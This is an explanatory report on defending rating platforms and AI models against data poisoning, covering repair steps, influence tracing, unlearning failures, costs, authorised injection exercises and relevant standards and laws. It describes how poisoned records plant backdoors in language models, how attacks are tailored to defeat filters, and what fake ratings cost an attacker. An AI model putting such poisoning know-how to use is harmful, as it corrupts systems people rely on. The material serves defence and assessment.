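A rising number of removals is just as ambiguous. Trustpilot removed 4.5 million reviews in 2024 and 7.8 million in 2025, while total reviews grew only from 61 million (according to SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*) to 70 million. Either fakes became more common or the company got better at finding them. The share of Tripadvisor reviews detected as fake roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, and NBC DFW reports that Tripadvisor considers better detection a major reason.

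Outside tests show that some fake reviews get through. *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes how reporters for the British consumer group Which? joined review brokers and posted fake reviews of an invented business on Google, where the reviews appeared. In 2019, Which?'s *Fake TripAdvisor reviews push world's best hotels up the rankings* reported that Tripadvisor removed 730 five-star reviews of the site's top-rated hotel in Jordan shortly after the group pointed them out. Tripadvisor said the group's method relied on too many assumptions, but the removals suggest that it doubted the reviews too. Neither test shows how often fakes get through overall, because Which? chose the cases.

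A platform could estimate that rate by auditing a random sample of published records. If the repair-shop platform checked 400 random ratings and found eight false ones, the true share would probably lie between 1% and 4%, or 200 to 800 of its 20,000 ratings. Random sampling is a poor way to find one dishonest shop, but the right way to measure how many false ratings the other checks miss.

### The order of repairs

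If an audit or a release test shows that false records have changed a model, the platform can repair it in this order:

1. Freeze training. Keep accepting ratings, but store them separately so that no new model learns from them yet.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the ratings, account details, saved models and tamper-evident logs before anyone deletes a suspicious account, because deleting it may also delete the device and payment data that link it to others.
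3. Trace the bad output back to the records that caused it.
4. Restore an earlier version of the model. If the current one is doing serious harm, do this before tracing, which may take days.
5. Close the write path the attacker used, remove the false records, retrain, and run the release tests with new questions about the affected shop.
6. Tell the people affected.

Google Maps does something similar to the first and last steps. When a business suddenly receives many spam reviews, Google removes them, pauses new reviews for that business, alerts the owner and shows customers a banner. The repair-shop platform could freeze one shop's score while the other 199 continue to update.

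### Tracing a bad answer to its records

When a score is a plain average, the platform can easily trace the effect of a suspicious group of ratings by removing them and recalculating. If removing 75 ratings from linked accounts lowers the shop's score from 4.2 to 3.6, those ratings account for the whole 0.6-point increase.

A trained model needs an estimate of each record's influence. Each training step on a record z changes the model's internal numbers by −η∇L(z), where L is the loss, ∇L is the list of its slopes with respect to those numbers, and η is the size of the step. If q is the chatbot's bad answer, that step changes the loss on q by about

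−η × ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. When the sum is large and positive, training on z made the bad answer more likely. The platform can add up these estimates over several saved versions of the model and inspect the records with the highest totals.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes two existing tools for tracing an attack back to the training records responsible. GAS uses a rescaled influence estimate, while Poison Forensics repeatedly sorts the records into clusters and rules some of them out. Both worked less well on unbalanced data, a concern for platforms where some shops have ten ratings and others a thousand. The paper's own method finds phones that send malicious updates in federated learning, but only if the server has kept copies of the model and of each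 phone's updates from some earlier rounds, so an operator has to start saving these copies long before it suspects an attack.

Real datasets don't come with a list of the records that caused a fault, so researchers test tracing tools by adding poisoned records themselves. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), a paper on language models, mixes a few harmful examples into a large clean set and measures how many of them a tool ranks at the top. The repair-shop platform could plant 50 poisoned ratings in a copy of its data and count how many appear in the tool's top 50.

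Influence estimates are approximate, so the platform should confirm them by retraining without the suspicious records. This test can mislead when there is more poison than the attack needs. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor but 100 did not. If an attacker had planted 1,000, an analyst who removed either half would still see the backdoor and might conclude that both halves were harmless. Training on trusted records plus one half at a time would show that each half is enough to create the backdoor.

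### Choosing a version to restore

The restored model should predate the first false record, which may be much older than the first complaint. If the owner added two false ratings a week for 60 weeks, last month's model is also corrupted. Going back 60 weeks would remove all the false ratings, but at one honest rating per shop per week it would discard 12,000 honest ones. That loss is acceptable for a few days while the platform prepares a better model.

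### Retraining with some of the poison still in the data

Retraining from scratch removes the influence of every record the platform leaves out, but false records that nobody has found stay in the training data. For an average, removing some of the false records undoes part of the damage. If the platform finds and removes 60 of the 75 false ratings, the shop's score falls from 4.2 to 3.78.

Retraining a backdoored model without the known false records may not improve it at all. In tests reported in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers had manipulated 1% of the training data. Even when the defender knew 80% of the manipulated records, retraining without them did not remove the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the remaining poisoned records teach the new model the same trigger. If an audit has found some false records, it is worth searching for others from the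 same accounts, devices and dates before paying for a training run.

### Unlearning methods and their failures

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed approximate unlearning, which adjusts an existing model to behave as if it had never seen certain records. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training.

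The researchers poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data for an image classifier, and also attacked GPT-2, an early language model that they had trained to judge film reviews. Some attacks lowered overall accuracy and others targeted particular images or a trigger word. No method removed the effects of every attack. These are the results for attacks on the image classifier's overall accuracy, using 50,000 training images:

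| Repair | Accuracy, 750 poisoned images | Accuracy, 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean images | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a copy to differ from the old model on the poison | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
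| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the poison | 10% | 10% |

Further training on clean images worked almost as well as full retraining, but three of the methods left the model worse than the attack had. The 10% accuracy for gradient ascent is what random guessing would achieve with ten classes.

The best method in this table typically failed against targeted attacks, even though the model stayed accurate overall. These failures matter more in the repair shop case, because the owner wants to change one recommendation and leave the rest alone.

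Pawelczyk and colleagues also hid faint random noise in some training images and checked whether the repaired model still responded to it. Traces of the noise remained after every repair method, although most methods did well on a standard privacy test, which checks whether anyone can tell that a record was in the training data. A platform should therefore judge a repair by asking the chatbot the brake question again, and give little weight to evidence that the model no longer retains particular ratings.

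The researchers suggest two explanations. Poisoned records change a model more than ordinary records do, so a little extra training can't undo the change. They also move the model in directions that clean records hardly affect, so training on more clean data doesn't reverse it. Experiments with much simpler models supported both explanations.

### Unlearning since then

*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) had already found similar limits, as no method could sufficiently reverse an attack that flipped 10,000 labels. *MUBox* (2025) reported more mixed results. Most methods it tried neutralised a backdoor in an image classifier, but several did poorly against flipped labels. One of them kept the model accurate with 2,500 flipped labels but not with 5,000.

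Unlearning can do better than retraining when the defender has identified only some of the poisoned records. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that a method called SSD, which weakens the parts of a model that matter most to the poisoned records, removed a simple backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of them. Schoepf and Foster improved the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But SSD did not remove the subtler attacks in Pawelczyk and colleagues' test of eight methods, so its success probably depends on how distinctive the poison is.

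*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies gradient ascent to models that summarise text, with a safeguard against the collapse shown in the table. The method takes very small steps, tests the model every ten steps on 500 clean examples, and returns to the previous saved version if quality falls below 95% of the original. Removing about 1,000 detected examples takes 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor. The method assumes that poisoned examples differ enough from clean ones that reversing their effect does little other harm.

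A platform may have deleted the original records, perhaps for legal reasons. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) addresses this case using new examples of the same kind of corruption, so the defender must know the type of attack but doesn't need the attacker's records. *Position* (2026), an essay on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", cites the results of Pawelczyk and colleagues as evidence that existing methods often fail.

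### What each repair costs

Full retraining takes more computing time than any other repair, but in some systems the platform can avoid part of it. If the model was trained on its records once, in date order, the platform can restore the last version saved before the attack and repeat only the training after that point. This doesn't work for a model trained on the data many times, because it had already been trained on the false records by the end of the first pass.

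Partitioned training also reduces the computing needed for retraining. If a platform splits its accounts among 250 separate models, one dishonest account affects one model, and retraining that model takes 0.4% of the computing needed to retrain them all. Seventy-five dishonest accounts would affect about 65 models, and retraining those would take 26%.

| Repair | Computing, as a share of full training | What it loses | Poison that can remain |
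|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Almost none | Everything learned since the saved version | Anything older than that version |
| Full retraining | 100% | Only the removed records | Records nobody has found |
| Retraining from a saved version | 20%, if the attack began four-fifths of the way through | Only the removed records | Records nobody has found |
| Retraining the affected parts | 26% in this example | Only the removed records | Records nobody has found |
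| Approximate unlearning | Up to 10% in the main tests | Often some accuracy | Effects of known records as well as unknown ones |

Training the 70-billion-parameter chatbot would cost about $12,300 to $24,600, so unlearning at 10% of that cost would save between $11,000 and $22,000. That is a small saving for a repair that may fail and leave the platform to pay for retraining anyway. Unlearning would save nothing on the shops' scores, since recalculating 200 averages takes a moment. It makes more sense for a model that costs millions to train, as a temporary measure while the operator prepares a clean version.

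Attackers can also increase the computation needed to repair a model. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes poisoned records designed so that deleting them introduces large errors into an approximate unlearning method. Once the errors pass a set limit, the operator has to retrain the model in full. An operator who plans only for quick deletions could have to do this for every one.

### Telling the people affected

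Customers who chose the shop while its score was inflated may want to have their brakes checked again. Rival shops lost business, and any company that copied the ratings or the model needs to know which versions were faulty. The platform should also write to the people whose ratings it removed, since some may be honest customers who can produce an invoice.

Platforms have not always told the public when they removed suspicious reviews. When Which? investigated hotels in 2019, Tripadvisor confirmed that it had removed such reviews from 14 of them in the previous year and penalised six of those hotels. Two had received a red warning badge, but none of the 14 pages carried a warning when Which? looked. A notice on the shop's page giving the dates and the number of removed ratings would let customers judge for themselves and explain why the score suddenly dropped from 4.2 to 3.6.

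## Judging whether the protections are adequate

A platform that has never found an attack may be well protected, or it may have missed every one. Assessors, business customers and regulators therefore need better evidence than a lack of detected attacks. They can ask how the protections work and have someone try to get past them.

### Evidence to request

An assessor could ask the repair-shop platform for six things and check each one:

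- The list of write paths. The assessor picks 60 stored records at random and asks how each one arrived. If 5% of all records came through a path missing from the list, there is a 95% chance that the sample will include at least one of them.
- The estimated cost of moving the cheapest valuable outcome, including the prices it assumes. An estimate for a typical shop is not enough. At $6.26 per false rating for an account and a booking fee, reaching 4.2 costs the shop with 100 ratings $469.50, but a new shop with ten ratings and the same average only about $50.
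- Rejection and false-rejection rates, with separate figures for new and established shops. Like the removal figures that review sites publish, a rejection rate means little on its own.
- Audit results, including how many records the auditor checked and how the auditor chose them.
- The log of a recent training run. The assessor recalculates the hash of the frozen data, compares it with the logged one, and confirms that a rating withdrawn before the run is absent.
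- A rehearsed rollback, with its date, how long it took and whether the restored model passed the release tests. Instructions that nobody has tried are much weaker evidence.

The platform can show its filter settings to the assessor in confidence and give customers only the results.

### An authorised injection exercise

None of this evidence directly measures how well the platform resists an attack. To measure this, the platform can authorise a tester to attack a copy of the system, so that no real customer relies on a false score. *AI Integrity* recommends larger exercises, led by the US government, in which private security companies try to poison leading AI models.

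On the repair-shop platform, the exercise could work like this:

1. The platform copies its ratings, models and checks to a separate system, and replays the past 12 weeks of ratings in their original order.
2. The tester gets a fixed budget, such as $125 per shop, and a list of current prices for accounts and bookings. At $6.26 each, the budget covers 19 false ratings.
3. The tester adds the false ratings and records their ID numbers in a sealed list. This marks them for counting and deletion, but the checks and moderators can't see the list.
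4. The tester also marks some past ratings that customers have confirmed with invoices, to count how many the checks wrongly reject. Otherwise the platform could do well by rejecting almost everything.
5. The platform updates its scores and retrains its models as usual.

The tester then measures the share of false ratings accepted, the change in the target's score or recommendations, and the time from the first false rating to its detection. The change in score or recommendations matters most, because even a small share of accepted ratings may cause it. Software can replay 12 weeks of ratings in an hour, but moderators can't work that fast, so part of the exercise has to run at normal speed. The moderators shouldn't know when it is happening.

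The tester should know how the checks work and design attacks to get past them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers defeated 13 defences against evasion by tailoring attacks to each one. The attacks on outlier filters show that defences against poisoning can fail in the same way.

A copy can't show whether rented phone numbers pass the real sign-up check. The tester can try that on the live site with accounts that never submit a rating.

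### A good average and one exposed shop

Suppose the platform has 200 established shops and one new shop with ten ratings averaging 3.6. The tester spends $125 on each shop in a separate run, and the checks accept eight of the 19 false ratings each time. In this invented scorecard, the assessor set the targets before the exercise.

| Measure | Target | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write paths on the list | All 7 | 7 | Pass |
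| False ratings accepted | At most 50% | 42% | Pass |
| Honest ratings wrongly rejected | At most 1% | 0.8% | Pass |
| Average change in a shop's score | At most 0.1 stars | 0.06 stars | Pass |
| Typical time to detection | At most 14 days | 9 days | Pass |
| Time to restore the previous model | At most 24 hours | 5 hours | Pass |
| Largest change in any shop's score | At most 0.2 stars | 0.62 stars | Fail |

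The platform passes every test except the one in the last row. The eight accepted ratings barely move a shop that already has 100, but they lift the new shop from 3.6 to 4.22, slightly above its rivals' average. One large change among 201 shops has almost no effect on the average change, so the assessor should set a limit for the worst outcome as well as the average. The assessor should do the same for honest ratings wrongly rejected, since the new shop could lose far more than 0.8% of its own.

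The exercise also improves the cost estimate. Because the checks reject more than half of the false ratings, the new shop's owner needs about $119, not $50, to get eight accepted. If the platform published no score until a shop had 50 ratings, the owner would need 40 accepted false ratings, which would cost about $595. However, an honest new shop that receives one rating a week would wait 40 weeks for a score.

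### Published standards and laws

Assessors have to choose most of these targets themselves. *AI Integrity* notes that no framework defines security levels for protecting AI systems from tampering, so a customer can't ask for a particular level. Four documents are still useful: the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, and a rule on fake reviews from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). None sets a numerical limit on how far false records may move a result.

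| Document | Legally binding in December 2026? | Whose conduct it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | No | Nobody's, as it only gives advice |
| ETSI standard | Not by itself, but a contract can require it | Developers, operators and those who control the data |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Not yet | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| FTC rule | Yes | Mainly businesses that write, buy or sell fake reviews |

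Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy creates no legal requirement or defence. They also do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on how the system is used. Like the US agencies' guidance on protecting stored data, the taxonomy helps an assessor choose what to test but does not define what counts as a pass.

### What the ETSI standard requires

ETSI, a European standards body, adopted its standard on December 8, 2025, and gave national bodies until September 30, 2026, to publish or endorse it. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no related EU directive or regulation on its page for the standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

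The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Several requirements match the assessor's evidence list. Developers must keep an audit trail covering models and datasets, and must document where public training data came from. Developers and operators must check data and inputs, and repeat the checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback. Both must also create and test a recovery plan.

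Some of the most useful measures are only recommendations. These include:

- considering data poisoning when analysing threats
- making sure that a known good version can be restored
- using independent security testers with relevant skills
- watching for gradual as well as sudden changes in a model's behaviour
- checking that users don't gain "unintended influence over the system".

ETSI requires companies to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which it defines to include data poisoning, but it doesn't say how large an attack a system must withstand. A customer can specify this in a contract, for example by requiring that an attacker who spends $125 be unable to move any shop's score by more than 0.2 stars.

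### The EU's duty on AI providers

Article 15 of the AI Act would make protection against poisoning a legal duty for some platforms. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must include measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data. Providers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a biased hiring system that becomes more biased after training on its own output.

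The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities. This wording may not cover a shop owner who posts false ratings from a registered account, since the platform allows account holders to submit ratings. The article's wording on data poisoning fits this case better because it doesn't mention authorisation.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to high-risk AI connected with products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

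Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether regular retraining on users' records would count as a significant design change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. A ranking of repair shops probably isn't high-risk, so Article 15 is unlikely ever to apply to the platform.

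### The US rule on fake reviews

The FTC rule took effect on October 21, 2024, and deals mainly with the people behind fake reviews. FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) includes the rule's full text. A business may not write, create or sell a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, used the service or had the experience described. It also may not buy reviews of itself that it knew or should have known were false. Star ratings without text also count as reviews.

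Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If a court treated the owner's 75 false ratings as separate violations, the maximum would be nearly $4 million, for an attack that costs $469.50. How much this deters an owner depends on the chance of being caught.

FTC staff explain in a set of questions and answers that a platform that merely hosts reviews has no duty under this rule to investigate them, even if it combines the star ratings. Ordinary consumers aren't liable for what they write, but brokers of fake reviews can be. A rival shop can't sue under the rule, because only the government can enforce it.

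The rule does bar businesses from claiming to show most or all reviews of what they sell while suppressing some for being negative, although they may remove reviews they reasonably believe are fake. An outlier filter that drops only one-star and two-star ratings could therefore cause legal trouble, depending on whether the platform counts as selling the repairs and what it tells customers about the ratings it shows.

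The rule covers reviews published on a website or platform, so it seems to exclude many kinds of false record, such as thumbs-up marks that only a chatbot's developer sees and phones' location reports. The rule also doesn't specifically ban asking only satisfied customers for reviews, but FTC staff warn that this could violate the FTC Act, a broader law against unfair and deceptive practices.

Public enforcement of the Consumer Reviews Rule began on December 22, 2025, when the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. The letters were not formal findings that anyone had broken the rule.

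In May 2026, the US Justice Department, acting for the FTC, and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company, and its owner. The FTC says the company created thousands of listings for home-repair firms that didn't exist, then posted fake five-star reviews to dilute one-star reviews from real customers. This closely resembles the repair-shop owner's attack, though these are only allegations. The government sued the business accused of writing the reviews, not the sites that displayed them.

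The FTC has been more lenient towards Rytr, an AI writing service. In December 2025, it cancelled a 2024 order that had banned the company from generating customer reviews. Mondaq reports that the FTC decided its original complaint did not meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC had brought the case under the FTC Act, not the newer rule.

### Do checklists only measure paperwork?

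A platform can satisfy a compliance checklist and still be easy to attack. *Article 15*, a guide to that article of the AI Act by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no items such as whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". A platform could truthfully answer yes even if its report showed that it had failed the test.

The paperwork is still useful because a platform has to trace damage before it can repair it. ETSI recommends recording the address of each scraped page and when the developer collected it. Developers usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all, and these details let them check whether a reported attack reached their data. A checklist can also record how far the worst-affected shop moved in an injection exercise and what the attack cost, instead of whether the platform ran the exercise.

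Even a measured result can mislead if the platform designs its system around the test. Suppose the platform responds to the failed scorecard by adding 90 imaginary ratings of 4.2 to the new shop's score. Eight false five-star ratings then move the score from 4.14 to 4.20, which stays within the 0.2-star limit. But the owner still needs just eight false ratings to match the rivals' 4.2, as before. The assessor should therefore also measure how many false ratings it takes to reach a valuable position, and let the tester choose some targets that the platform doesn't know in advance.

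Vassilev and colleagues note that many defences have no theoretical guarantee. Testing can help block many routes and make an attack too difficult for some people, but it can't show that every attack will fail. Anyone reporting a pass should therefore state the budget, the date and the attacks tried.

A passing result also becomes less reliable as the system changes. ETSI recommends treating a major update like a new model and testing it again. The repair-shop platform could run a small automated exercise before every update, and repeat the full exercise whenever it adds a write path, changes a check or finds that accounts have become much cheaper.
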